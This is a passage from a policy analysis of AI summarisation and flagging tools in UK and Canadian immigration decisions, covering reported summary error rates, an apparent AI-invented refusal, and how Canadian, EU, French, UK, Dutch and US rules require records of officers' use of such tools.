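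The department had piloted both tools between May and December 2024. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with ACS spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript than a comparison group, which implies that a review took about 49 minutes instead of 72. Caseworkers with APS saved 37 minutes per case on country research. The quality of decisions seemed much the same with and without the tools. But the trials were small, with 15 caseworkers in the comparison group in each phase of the ACS pilot, and they relied on what staff reported about their own work.

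Specialists also read every ACS summary before a caseworker could use it, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information. The pilot therefore tested how caseworkers decide with summaries that have already been checked, so its finding on decision quality is weak evidence about live use, where most summaries get no such check. When asked in a parliamentary question in April 2026 how the department would keep faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers, Norris pointed to the general quality checks on interviews and decisions and to plans for a feedback system, but did not mention any step to filter out faulty summaries.

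### Forty-five failures in 203 summaries

After the rollout, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), which draws on freedom of information responses, reports that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The other 19 have no reported result. Summaries that fail or that somebody flags go to a second review, and 30 of the 56 reviewed failed it. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the group's conclusion that 22% of the sample was unfit for use at the first stage and 15% at the second. The 15% is 30 out of 203, and it is the fairer figure if the second review corrects mistakes made in the first.

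The Home Office explained in September that a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview. Relevance, one of the five criteria on the marking form, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts. As Illingworth points out, a bad score for relevance can't by itself make a summary fail. A specialist might still judge a summary not useful because it omits the central part of the claim. But a summary could describe a claimant's journey accurately, leave out one of her two arrests and pass.

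| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All of them | 203 |
| What counted as a failure | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or a low score for consistency |
| Failures | 9% | 22% at the first review, 15% after the second |
| What followed | Specialists removed the summary before use | A second review |

Open Rights Group concludes that the error rate has risen since the pilot. That may be right, but the two tests measured different things. If the live test is more lenient about omissions, as it appears to be, the true rise could be larger than the reported rise.

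The group's claim that specialists checked 0.3% of summaries is less reliable, because the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The estimate multiplies an average of 17,515 cases a month by four to get about 70,000, then divides the 203 checked summaries by that total. But the tool ran for only about three of those four months, and a case the department handles in a given month need not involve a new summary. The number of people waiting for a first decision had also fallen below 50,000 in November 2025. The true share is therefore probably higher than 0.3%, but it would reach the Home Office's 2% target for routine checks on asylum decisions only if the tool had produced no more than about 10,000 summaries.

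The share of summaries that specialists looked at hardly affects the accuracy of the estimated error rate. If they picked the 203 summaries at random, the first-stage figure is accurate to within about six percentage points whether the total was 10,000 or 70,000. The share matters more to an individual claimant, because it is roughly the chance that a specialist looked at her summary.

### Does the caseworker's own reading catch the errors?

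The Home Office has responded to critics by saying that people decide asylum claims and the tools only assist them. Caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, and they must open the full country note instead of relying on APS's summary of it. The quality framework includes a check on whether the caseworker considered every document. If caseworkers follow these rules, a bad summary does little harm beyond wasting some time.

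Illingworth doubts that the rules are compatible with the time saving. The 23 minutes saved are time spent reading the transcript, so he thinks the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. A more innocent explanation is that a caseworker who returns to a claim weeks after the interview can probably read 50 pages faster with an outline in mind, and pilot users did describe the summary as a refresher. The timings are consistent with both explanations, and a log of which pages caseworkers opened would help more than another average to distinguish between them.

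The caseworkers interviewed for the pilot felt that the summaries had not influenced their decisions. They may not have been able to tell, since a caseworker who relies on a summary doesn't know what it left out. The designers left references to the transcript out of the pilot version to keep the tool simple, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for its source. The Home Office said it could revisit that choice.

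Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If they had compared every summary with its transcript, a failure rate of 15% or more should have produced far more reports. But busy people seldom write to such inboxes, so the low number is poor evidence either that caseworkers read carelessly or that the summaries are good.

There is even less evidence about APS. In the pilot, caseworkers reported that it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. Norris wrote in April 2026 that specialists were still testing it. According to EIN, his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed by August that the testing had ended.

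The claimant is the person best placed to notice that a fact is missing. Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but they can't see the summary, and Turley has acknowledged that the department does not specifically tell them about the use of AI. In March 2026, EIN reported, three barristers concluded in a legal opinion that parts of this practice are likely to be unlawful, particularly the failure to inform applicants. Open Rights Group commissioned the opinion, so it is one side's legal advice, but the point about fairness is still strong because claimants can't correct mistakes in a summary they don't know about.

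### The borders inspectorate's view

The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, John Tuckett, has taken a more limited position than the campaigners. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026) described the use of AI as in its infancy and the reliability of APS as "varied", and none of his three recommendations concerns AI specifically. His inspectors finished gathering evidence in December 2025, months before the rollout of ACS, so the report does not assess its summaries. According to Open Rights Group, nobody independent had inspected either tool by October 2026. The inspectorate does examine the kind of country information that APS draws on, although accurate information can still be summarised inaccurately. The inspectorate's *Current inspections* lists a November 2026 report on the material for Bangladesh and Syria.

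Inspectors found evidence that Home Office staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters. The department had not approved these tools for this work, which makes this the most troubling finding about AI in Tuckett's report. Managers said they had dealt with these instances. In a survey in July 2025, 38 of 252 caseworkers said they had used AI tools other than ACS and APS in their interviews or decisions. Some of that use may have been harmless. But if a caseworker pastes a paragraph from ChatGPT into a letter, the Home Office's own tools won't record it, and the letter will look like any other.

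Tuckett's report also shows why it would be unfair to expect the summaries to be perfect. By the inspectors' count, only 54% of sampled asylum decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory. Even without ACS, caseworkers had recorded or assessed relevant facts poorly, and some had asked claimants to keep their answers short. Neither the pilot nor the later sampling measured how often caseworkers overlook an important fact when working from the transcript alone, and that rate might be high too.

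### What did IRCC's notice to Adé prove?

Kémy Adé, the immunologist whom IRCC refused permanent residence, at least learned that generative AI had played some part in her case. IRCC's notice is good evidence of this because the department had reason not to disclose it. According to a Toronto Star story relayed by Slashdot, this was believed to be the first refusal in which IRCC explicitly referred to using generative AI.

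The notice is much weaker evidence that an officer verified the text. It gives a general assurance about "all generated content" without identifying which sentences came from the software. If IRCC's system attaches the notice automatically, it would appear whether or not anybody had checked the text. The robot panels in the refusal weaken that evidence further.

Her lawyer's theory that the software hallucinated, or made up, the duties is plausible, but such a sentence could get into a refusal in other ways.

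| What may have happened | What the record would show |
|---|---|
| The model invented the duties | Her own documents went in, and the wrong duties came out |
| The model summarised another applicant's documents | Somebody else's employment letter was among the inputs |
| The model described a standard occupation instead of her job | The prompt or the inputs included a general job description |
| An officer copied the wrong text into the refusal | The generated text described her job correctly |

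In the last case the software worked correctly. If the model read another applicant's documents, somebody else's file may now contain a summary of Adé's work in immunology. A reviewer with only the notice and the refusal letter could not tell these cases apart, but adding the generated text and the model's inputs would let them do so in a few minutes.

Powell (2026) reports in *When AI gets it wrong* that IRCC reopened the file after Adé's lawyer asked it to reconsider. This was better for Adé than a year in court, but reopening a file can leave the cause of the refusal unexplained. When a department withdraws a refusal, a court usually has nothing left to review, so nobody has to produce a record of how the refusal came about.

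It also helped Adé that the mistake was absurd. If the summary had described her as a laboratory technician, the duties would have sounded plausible for someone at a university, and the officer might have refused her on the same ground. She would still have known the description was wrong, but a judge reading the refusal might have taken it for an officer's harsh but reasonable view of her letters.

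### Reasons without a reasoner

The American law professor Frank Pasquale sees a problem with generated reasons even when they are accurate and well argued. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, Pasquale (2025) argues that in many cases a human should have to work out the reasons for a decision in response to the affected person's arguments. He would allow automation for simple, low-stakes questions, such as fishing licence applications, if people can appeal to a human within a reasonable time.

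His main example is Nevada's plan to use a Google service in disputes over unemployment benefits. The software reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommends an outcome with a supporting analysis. A human referee signs the ruling or revises it. The state hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. If those five minutes include the referee's review, it is hard to see how the referee could read the transcript of a contested hearing in that time. A Nevada court is not allowed to substitute its judgment for the referee's, so a factual mistake in a signed ruling may be very hard to undo.

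One reply is that signing the reasons makes them the officer's own, whoever drafted them. Officials have long signed other people's words. Clerks draft for judges, civil servants draft for ministers, and Chinook gives IRCC's officers ready-made refusals. Pasquale cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who argues that rubber-stamping can sometimes be a sensible way to reach decent decisions without using too many resources.

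Pasquale answers that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world the clerk has lived in, while a language model only predicts words. This seems the weaker of his two arguments. A false statement about a refused claimant's arrest is a greater danger to her than an accurate one whose author has never feared arrest, and a tired official can also write without empathy.

His stronger argument is that the law sometimes requires the decision-maker to think about the evidence personally, whoever writes the reasons. In *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about land sacred to Aboriginal women, a minister who had to consider written representations relied on a summary of them, and the court held that this was not enough. Justice Kiefel wrote that he would then be considering "someone else's view of them". Justice Burchett accepted that others could help the minister find out what the documents contained,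 as long as he knew their contents and weighed them himself.

That case depended on the wording of one Australian statute, and courts elsewhere have accepted summaries more readily. Pasquale doubts that a minister must read every page of a 700-page submission. Burchett's distinction still fits the Home Office's rules well. A clerk's memo is a fair comparison if a caseworker uses the summary to find her way around the transcript and then reads the transcript. But reading only the summary creates a problem under *Tickner*, whether a model or a colleague wrote it.

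The comparison with a human drafter fails when somebody later tries to find out what happened. A department can ask a human drafter what she read and why she left something out, and she can swear an affidavit or answer questions in court. A language model can't testify, and running it again with the same instructions may produce a different summary. The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt for ACS, which is the set of instructions it gives the model. Illingworth reconstructed a prompt, sat a mock interview himself and generated the summary a hundred times to show how it changes.

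Generated text also differs from templates because it can include details specific to the applicant. Canadian judges have become suspicious of stock paragraphs, which are recognisable because they fit thousands of people, and have treated specific details as a sign that an officer read the file. In *Haghshenas*, one such detail was that the business plan did not mention a warehouse. A language model can also point out a gap like that. Once officers have such tools, a reference to the missing warehouse shows only that an officer or a program processed the plan, and a court that wants to know whether the officer read it will need other evidence.

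The same problem can arise on appeal. Immigration judges in the UK have received training on a restricted version of Copilot for preparing cases, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. The software can point out evidence that a decision fails to address, which might help a judge catch facts that ACS omitted. But if the judge also works mainly from a generated summary, they could miss the same fact as the original decision-maker.

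### Four things to keep

When officers use generated text, the department needs records that it wouldn't need for a spreadsheet or a sorting rule. The most basic is the text exactly as the officer saw it, with the time it appeared, because nobody can reliably recreate it afterwards. If the officer can ask for another version, the department should keep every version. An officer who generates three summaries and relies on the harshest has made a choice, and a record of only the last summary wouldn't show it.

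To check a summary, a reviewer also needs the version of the transcript that went into the model, ideally with a link from each sentence of the summary to the passage behind it. The version matters because claimants can correct their interview record. Suppose a claimant said that soldiers arrested her in May, the interpreter said March, and she later corrects the date. A summary made before the correction will still have the wrong month. The caseworker may then see a contradiction with her written statement and conclude that she is lying.

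For APS, the file should record the caseworker's question as part of the source, because asking "Can she live safely in the capital?" rather than "What dangers would she face in the capital?" may bring back different parts of the same country note. The file should also identify the edition of the note, because country conditions change and departments update their advice.

The third item is the prompt, along with the model's version and settings. A prompt for "the main events" will produce a different summary from one for "the main events and any inconsistencies", and a caseworker who doesn't know about the second instruction may take the list of inconsistencies as a sign that this claimant is unusually unreliable. Open Rights Group warned in January 2026 that language models remain unpredictable even with added constraints, and that models trained largely on English-language, Western sources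 may misinterpret people whose first language isn't English. If the Home Office found such a fault in one version, it would need to know which claims that version had summarised. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in a policy briefing for Parliament, call for remedies for the applicants already affected, which the department can't offer without identifying those applicants.

The caseworker's corrections are the best evidence of human work, and software can record them by comparing the generated draft with the final text. If a caseworker changes "she claims she was detained" to "she was detained for nine days (answer 47)", the caseworker has very probably gone back to the transcript. An unchanged draft is harder to interpret, because a careful reader would also leave a good summary unchanged. A short note of which passages the caseworker checked would help, though people can fill in such notes without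 checking anything.

Corrections also have to reach the next person who opens the file. If a tribunal finds that the soldiers came in May and the Home Office has to reconsider the claim, the new caseworker may start with the old summary, which still dates the arrest to March.

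## What do current rules require officials to record?

A department will reliably keep the text its officers saw, or the prompt behind it, only if a rule requires it to. Several governments now have rules on automation in public decisions. How useful these rules are to a court depends on whether they require a record, for each decision, of what the tool did and what the officer did with its output.

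Most of the rules impose duties that only partly overlap with that test. If IRCC had to describe its systems publicly, it would publish an entry explaining that it compares employers' addresses with past fraud cases. If it had to log their operation, its software would record that it attached "check employment" to Rosa Quispe's file at 10:42 on a Tuesday. If it had to explain its decisions, it would tell Quispe that there had been a warning and what the officer made of it. A department could fulfil any one of these duties thoroughly and neglect the other two.

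### Which tools Canada's directive covers

Canada's federal departments must follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that manages the federal administration, launched in 2019. The latest amendments date from 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

The directive's best feature is its scope, which covers partial as well as full automation, including cases where an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The guide's examples include sorting applications by complexity with machine-defined criteria, scoring a client, summarising a client's information for an officer and combining information from several sources. The sorting and the warning in Quispe's case would count, and the display probably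 would too. A department can't avoid the directive just by having an officer sign off on the decision, as it might try to do under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The directive still has sizeable gaps. It binds about 97 institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency. It excludes systems that only apply clear criteria from legislation, such as a minimum age, and systems used purely for research, though it covers pilots that affect real clients. National security systems are exempt, although the guide encourages departments to comply as far as they can and describes the official approach to these systems as still evolving.

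The directive also applies only to systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified since. Chinook dates from 2018, so IRCC could argue that the directive doesn't cover it. An applicant could reply that later versions added functions that might affect decisions, which is the guide's test for a significant modification. If the directive doesn't cover Chinook, it doesn't require IRCC to document the tool.

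### How a questionnaire sets the human's role

The directive's requirements depend on a system's impact level, which the department determines itself using a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. The department converts its risk score into a percentage. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV anything higher.

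The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but allowed a system at Level I or II to decide without direct human involvement. Under the current guidance, the extent of human involvement still depends on the level.

A department that earns at least 80% of the points for precautions may deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose a system scores 98 of 169, or 58%, which puts it in Level III. With good precautions, the score falls to about 83, or 49%, and the system drops to Level II. Under the 2023 rules, the department would no longer need a human to make the final decision. Rewarding precautions is reasonable, but the questions about them cover audit trails, so the points a department gains for recording its decisions could help remove the requirement that a human make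 them.

Another instruction, which is harder to defend, requires a department to select the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question. This is suitably strict for questions about precautions, but on a question about risk, a department that hasn't found out whether its system could do lasting harm gets a better rating than one that has found out it could.

By June 2025, departments had published 26 assessments, 11 of them from IRCC, and Tao found that none had rated a project as high or very high impact. The projects included a tool that mines data for signs that an applicant is inadmissible and a facial recognition app for people facing removal from Canada. If he is right, the rule that a human must make the final decision had not applied to any of these projects. IRCC nevertheless chooses to have its officers make every refusal.

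Even at Levels III and IV, the 2023 directive required "specific human intervention points" without describing what the person should do at them. Tao had already made this complaint in a 2024 blog post on the human role in these systems, "The DADM's Noticeable Silence", whose title uses the directive's initials. An official who approved a system's output without reviewing it would satisfy a rule that a human must make the final decision.

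### What Canadian departments have to document

The 2023 directive required departments to document "the decisions of automated decision systems", mainly so they could monitor and report on the systems. That wording covers what the tool did but doesn't clearly cover what the officer did next.

The Government of Canada's November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed to go further. Departments would have had to document a system's assessments as well as its decisions, so they would have had to record a warning even if it decided nothing. They would also have had to document "human overrides", which would have repeated the imbalance in the Home Office's IPIC tool, whose users explain only their disagreements. In Quispe's case, the department would have had to document an officer's choice to clear the warning, but not a choice to accept it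 and refuse her.

Another part of the draft would have closed most of that gap. Anyone refused a benefit or service with the help of a system at Level II or above would have received an explanation of the main factors behind the output and of "how the system output was used by human officers". Quispe would have learned about the shared address from her refusal letter, provided IRCC rated the tool at Level II or above.

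It is uncertain how much of this became binding. The government's summary of the June 2025 amendments mentions greater transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials and better monitoring, but not overrides or explanations of how officers use an output. Some requirements also have different section numbers in the current guidance than in the draft, so the text changed again before the government adopted it. If the clause on officers was adopted unchanged, Canada's rule is the most useful of any country discussed here, at least as written.

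### A policy that applicants can't easily enforce

Departments must follow the directive, and the Treasury Board can discipline one that doesn't. The 2023 text referred to measures under the Financial Administration Act, but the 2024 draft removed that section. Tao and several scholars he cites call the directive non-binding, which is also fair, since it is government policy and a refused applicant can't sue simply because IRCC broke it. According to Tao's paraphrase of an internal document, IRCC itself regards the directive as a low bar.

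Publication is also slow. IRCC did not release a 2018 expert review of its visitor-visa model until January 2025. Tao adds that, unlike with a new regulation, the public has no formal chance to comment on an assessment before a system goes live.

The Canadian Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and automated decision-making in Immigration Law* (2025), a January letter to IRCC from its immigration lawyers' section, called for urgent provisions on AI in both the immigration act and its regulations. It cited the court's warning in *Mehrara* about daily deletion. A later submission, which Tao quotes, proposed binding principles that included notice, regular audits and human review, with regulations to make disclosure mandatory.

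The letter also quotes the Auditor General's 2023 audit of applications from spouses and partners already in Canada. The tool had sent almost all applications from Haitian citizens to manual processing, and those applicants waited twice as long for a final decision. Applicants from India and South Korea had their eligibility approved automatically more often and waited less than average. The auditors accepted that the Haitian files may have been more complex, but IRCC had not examined how far complexity explained the delay. The auditors could find this pattern because the department had recorded where the tool sent each file, but those records did not show how an officer treated any particular file.

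### The EU's AI Act: logs first, explanations on request

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI as high-risk if it helps authorities examine visa, residence or asylum applications, or assesses eligibility for essential public benefits. Software that only follows rules written entirely by people is generally not AI under the Act. A system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task may also fall outside the high-risk category, unless it profiles people. A department could try to describe a summariser as preparatory, much as SCHUFA described its score.

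Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can detect risks and monitor how the system works. The Act leaves the exact contents of the log open for most systems, but it lists minimum contents for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. These include the identity of the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for tools that flag visa applications or summarise asylum interviews.

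Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or override an output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, tell people that it is using the system to make or help make decisions about them, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

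These articles would give a court better evidence than it gets from Chinook, whose working material lasts a day, but they would still fall short of the test. A log may show that a warning appeared at 10:42 and that the officer refused the application at 10:51, without showing whether the officer believed the warning. Article 14 guarantees that the officer could have overridden the warning, which a judge looking into fettering needs to know. It does not guarantee that the officer considered doing so. Keeping logs for six months may also not be enough, because litigation can last longer and an applicant who learns of the tool late may find that the agency has lawfully deleted the log.

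Article 86 comes closer because, according to Brandes, it entitles a person to be told what part the AI system played in the decision and what the decision's main elements were. The right applies only when the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not rest "solely" on the output, so the right still applies when a human signs the decision. An agency could hardly explain the system's role honestly without mentioning what the officer did with the output. But the person has to ask for the explanation, and an agency that kept no note at the time would have to reconstruct it.

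People affected by these systems will have to wait for most of this. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* (McGinley, 2026) reports that the European Parliament approved amendments on 16 June 2026 that significantly changed the timetable. Parliament and the EU's member states had both entered the negotiations with 2 December 2027 as the new date for the group of uses that includes visas, asylum and benefits, so Articles 12, 14 and 26 should apply to those uses from then. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which kept its August 2026 date in the Commission's original proposal for the delay. But that proposal postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so an agency might answer an early request by arguing that no system yet counts as high-risk.

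For EU institutions and agencies, the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) recommends that oversight be "clearly defined, properly documented", with more formal arrangements where the risk is higher. An agency could meet that with a good manual on how oversight works in general, without recording what an official did in a particular case.

EU law already demands a more specific statement from a social media company that removes a post. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the company must tell the user which facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, which rule the post broke and how to challenge the removal. Brandes studied 25 real statements from 25 platforms, using a language model to code them and then checking its coding. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the content fell under the rule. The sample is small, but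 it suggests that a duty to fill in fields can produce completed forms that explain very little.

### France: the degree and mode of the algorithm's contribution

French law has had a rule close to the test since 2017. When an agency bases an individual decision on algorithmic processing, even partly, its notice must tell the person so. If the person asks, article R. 311-3-1-2 of the code on relations between the public and the administration obliges the agency to explain, in intelligible form:

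- the degree and mode of the algorithm's contribution to the decision
- the data it processed and where they came from
- the parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting, as applied to that person
- the operations it carried out

"Degree and mode of contribution" is a good phrase because it covers everything from a program that decides alone to a warning that an officer glances at, and it avoids any argument over whether the output was really the decision. If Quispe had applied to a French agency with the same tools, the agency would have had to tell her that the software matched her employer's address with an earlier fraud. To describe the degree of contribution accurately, it would also have had to find out how the officer had used the match.

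The agency may have trouble finding out, because the article requires it to answer but does not explicitly require a note when the officer decides. If Quispe asked four months later, someone would have to question an officer who had since handled hundreds of other files and whose sincere answer could still be a guess. The agency is also allowed to withhold information that the law protects, including some about how the state detects offences, and that might well cover a risk indicator for forged documents.

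University admissions in France show that the rule can be relaxed where a human committee decides. Universities rank applicants through a national platform called Parcoursup, and some use their own algorithms to help prepare the ranking. Parliament exempted these algorithms from the ordinary disclosure rules to protect the secrecy of the committees' deliberations. A students' union went to court after a university refused to hand over its algorithm. In April 2020, the Constitutional Council upheld the exemption but required universities to publish their criteria after each admissions round and to state how far they had used algorithms. Applicants can therefore see the algorithm's role in the round as a whole, and can ask for the criteria and academic reasons behind their own result.

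The case is evidence that one institution resisted, but it doesn't show how most agencies behave. Outsiders can't easily measure compliance with R. 311-3-1-2 because the agency answers only the person who asked, and people who overlook the notice won't ask.

### Public registers in the UK and the Netherlands

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers systems rather than individual decisions. Departments fill in a template for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. The template has fields for how the tool fits into the decision process and how people review its output. Central government departments have had to use the standard since 2024, under government policy rather than statute. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025.

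More entries would help journalists and campaigners, who otherwise depend on freedom of information requests that can take years. Those entries would be less useful to someone who has received a refusal letter. For example, an entry for the Home Office's asylum summariser could state that caseworkers must read the whole transcript, but it could not show whether the caseworker on that person's case had done so.

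Public bodies also have duties beyond the standard. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that partly automated decisions will often carry transparency and review obligations even when they fall outside Article 22. These may come from wider data protection law or from other rules for public bodies. A council that puts a human in the loop will therefore often still have to disclose information, but LOTI's point is about transparency in general and doesn't establish a duty to log each officer's work.

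Dutch cities adopted registers early. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies the register of one unnamed municipality. The register lists 18 systems in use and two retired ones. The study focuses on Avola, a tool that turns welfare law into rules and helps caseworkers judge whether someone qualifies for benefits.

The entry for Avola is fairly full. It covers the data, the legal articles behind the rules, the impact assessments and the complaints procedure, and it describes caseworkers as having discretion over the final decision. Because that description is general, a claimant could not tell from it whether their own caseworker accepted Avola's answer without a second look or spent an afternoon on the case.

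De Troya and colleagues brought together eight people from the municipality, civil society groups and municipal ombudsmen's offices to map the system around the tool. They drew on the participants' knowledge to identify hazards that they could not have found from the register alone, including wrongly denied benefits, a decline in the system's performance and people being unable to contest a wrongful decision. A study with eight participants can't establish how often such things happen, but it does show that a well-kept entry can leave out what an applicant would most want to know.

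According to earlier research cited in the study, compiling a register also makes an organisation take stock of its algorithms and check that somebody has assessed the risks. The Dutch register lists Avola as high risk even though the tool only applies written law. The Canadian directive might exclude a similar tool because it follows legislated rules without replacing judgment, and the AI Act might not treat it as AI. The Dutch choice seems sounder, because a claimant can lose a benefit when somebody codes a statute wrongly.

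### Homeland Security and the "principal basis"

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets safeguards for US federal agencies' use of high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must assess the system's impact, train staff, let people appeal and give the public a way to comment, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

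Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that the Department of Homeland Security uses the words "principal basis" as a loophole. The department's inventory lists several tools that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact, but the department decided that they were not, saying it doesn't fully rely on their output when it makes decisions or acts. Froude is an analyst at Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group that has opposed the Trump administration in court, but the argument relies mostly on the department's own inventory entries.

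One entry concerns border surveillance towers, whose software detects people, vehicles or animals and alerts border agents. Homeland Security says the AI "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. This is convincing for the dispatch, because if agents drive to a spot because the tower flagged it, the alert is surely a principal basis for the trip, whatever they decide when they get there. The alert is less clearly a principal basis for an arrest that follows, since by then the agents have met the person.

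Froude also claims more broadly that people can't review an AI's output without being influenced by it. The university admissions experiment doesn't support so general a claim, because changing the score made almost no difference on average. Some professionals do resist a tool's influence, but Homeland Security would need evidence that its own agents do, and human review alone isn't evidence of that.

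Even if this argument succeeded, it would not give an affected person a record of how the AI was used in their case. None of the safeguards Froude lists requires the agency to record what the AI showed an agent in each case and how the agent responded. An appeal might reveal some of this, if the person knew enough to raise it.

### Which of these duties can a person enforce?

The table compares what the rules require and who can enforce them against an agency. For Canada, it uses the 2023 text unless otherwise noted.

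| Regime | Describe the system publicly | Log or document its operation | Explain its part in one decision | Record what the officer did with the output | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: directive | Yes, through a published assessment | Yes, the system's decisions | Yes, for refusals at higher levels | Overrides and an account of officers' use, in the 2024 draft | The Treasury Board |
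| EU: AI Act | Yes, but migration and asylum entries are not public | Yes, logs for at least six months | Yes, on request | Only who verified a remote biometric match | Regulators; the person, for the explanation |
| France: R. 311-3-1-2 and related articles | Yes, the main rules | No | Yes, on request | No separate duty, though an accurate answer needs it | The person, in court |
| UK: recording standard | Yes | No | No | No | Central government |
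| Netherlands: municipal register | Yes | No | No | No | Mainly the city itself |
| US: M-25-21 | Partly, through inventories | No log of each decision | No, but a chance to appeal | No | The agency and the White House |

France gives people the best means of finding out what an algorithm contributed to a decision about them. If an agency refuses to explain, they can go to the commission that handles access to administrative documents and then to an administrative court. If a program alone made the decision, French law also makes the decision void when the notice fails to mention the algorithm. This gives agencies a strong reason to mention it, but does little for people whose cases were also handled by an official.

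Article 86 of the AI Act will also give the affected person a right to an explanation once it takes full effect. The duties on logging and oversight, however, are enforced by regulators. A person can complain to a regulator but has no general right under the Act to see the log. A national court might still order an agency to produce the log as evidence. Because the Act requires logs to be kept, the log should exist for at least the first six months.

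In Canada, the UK and the United States, these instruments are instructions from one part of government to another, but they may still support an argument in court. Under *Vavilov*, a Canadian decision-maker who departs from established internal practice has to justify doing so, and English courts generally expect departments to follow their published policies unless they have good reason not to. A lawyer could rely on either principle. But if IRCC breached the directive by leaving the warning out of Quispe's record, the omission would hide the warning from her, and she would have to learn that it had existed before she could challenge the breach.

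## What should the record say, and what are the objections to keeping it?

Few of these rules would help Rosa Quispe's officer decide what to write down when "check employment" appears on the screen. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) set out what records an organisation should keep about a system from the day it orders one. Brandes asks what the record of a single decision must contain. Together they give a department most of what it would need to list what its officers should record.

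### Records at each stage of a system's life

Cobbe and colleagues take their approach from English administrative law, which treats a decision as a process that begins before anyone decides and continues into the decision's effects. They call an automated process reviewable if the people who run it keep enough records along the way for others to assess it. Courts review officials' decisions without knowing how the official's brain works, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that courts can mostly review automated decisions without an explanation of the model's inner workings. Courts need to know what people put into the system, what came out and what people did with the output.

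The framework has four stages. The last column applies it to the warning on Quispe's file.

| Stage | What the department should keep | For "check employment" |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The system's purpose, what it replaces, risk assessments, contracts with suppliers | Why the department wanted the warning, and whether anybody considered honest applicants |
| Model building | Sources of data, choices made in preparing them, rejected options, test results | Why the tool matches addresses instead of company names, and how often that misfired in testing |
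| Decision-making | Inputs and outputs, what users saw, training and procedures, what followed | The match, the warning as the officer saw it, and what the officer did |
| Investigation | Audits, findings, corrections, and what the department disclosed to whom | Whether anybody noticed that another firm supplied the forged letters, and which other files have the same warning |

The model-building row matters because Quispe's own file would show only the warning. The tool is supposed to find employers linked to forgery, but it looks for addresses instead, and her employer shares its building with a dozen firms. Cobbe and colleagues want a record of such proxies (stand-ins for what a system can't measure directly) and of why somebody chose them. If the department kept one, a judge could see whether anybody had thought about shared offices.

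Some records are hard to obtain unless the department plans for them at the start. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who couldn't find out how a system had calculated rent subsidies, because the outside company that owned it claimed intellectual property in it. They recommend that departments ensure they can audit their suppliers or compel them to provide information.

At the decision-making stage, they insist on records of "what actually occurs", because daily practice tends to differ from the manual. For example, a rule that officers must open every employment letter is poor evidence that an officer opened the wholesaler's letter.

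They say records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever has to use them. They don't recommend keeping everything, because a reviewer who receives too much may understand less. They leave the format to others.

### Ten questions about one decision

Brandes proposes a format for the record of one decision. His examples are a dataset label, the release of an image and a change to a clinical-trial registry, so applying the format to a visa refusal is an extension. He calls a record sufficient if it is true and lets somebody with no other information, apart from the material it refers to, use it in four ways: to explain the outcome, to bound it (tell what people may rely on it for), to re-derive it or see why nobody can, and to challenge it.

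He derives ten questions from these uses by a removal test. If a record lacks the answer to just one question, it should fail for at least one use.

| Question | Uses that need the answer |
|---|---|
| What did somebody assert, and who? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Explain, bound |
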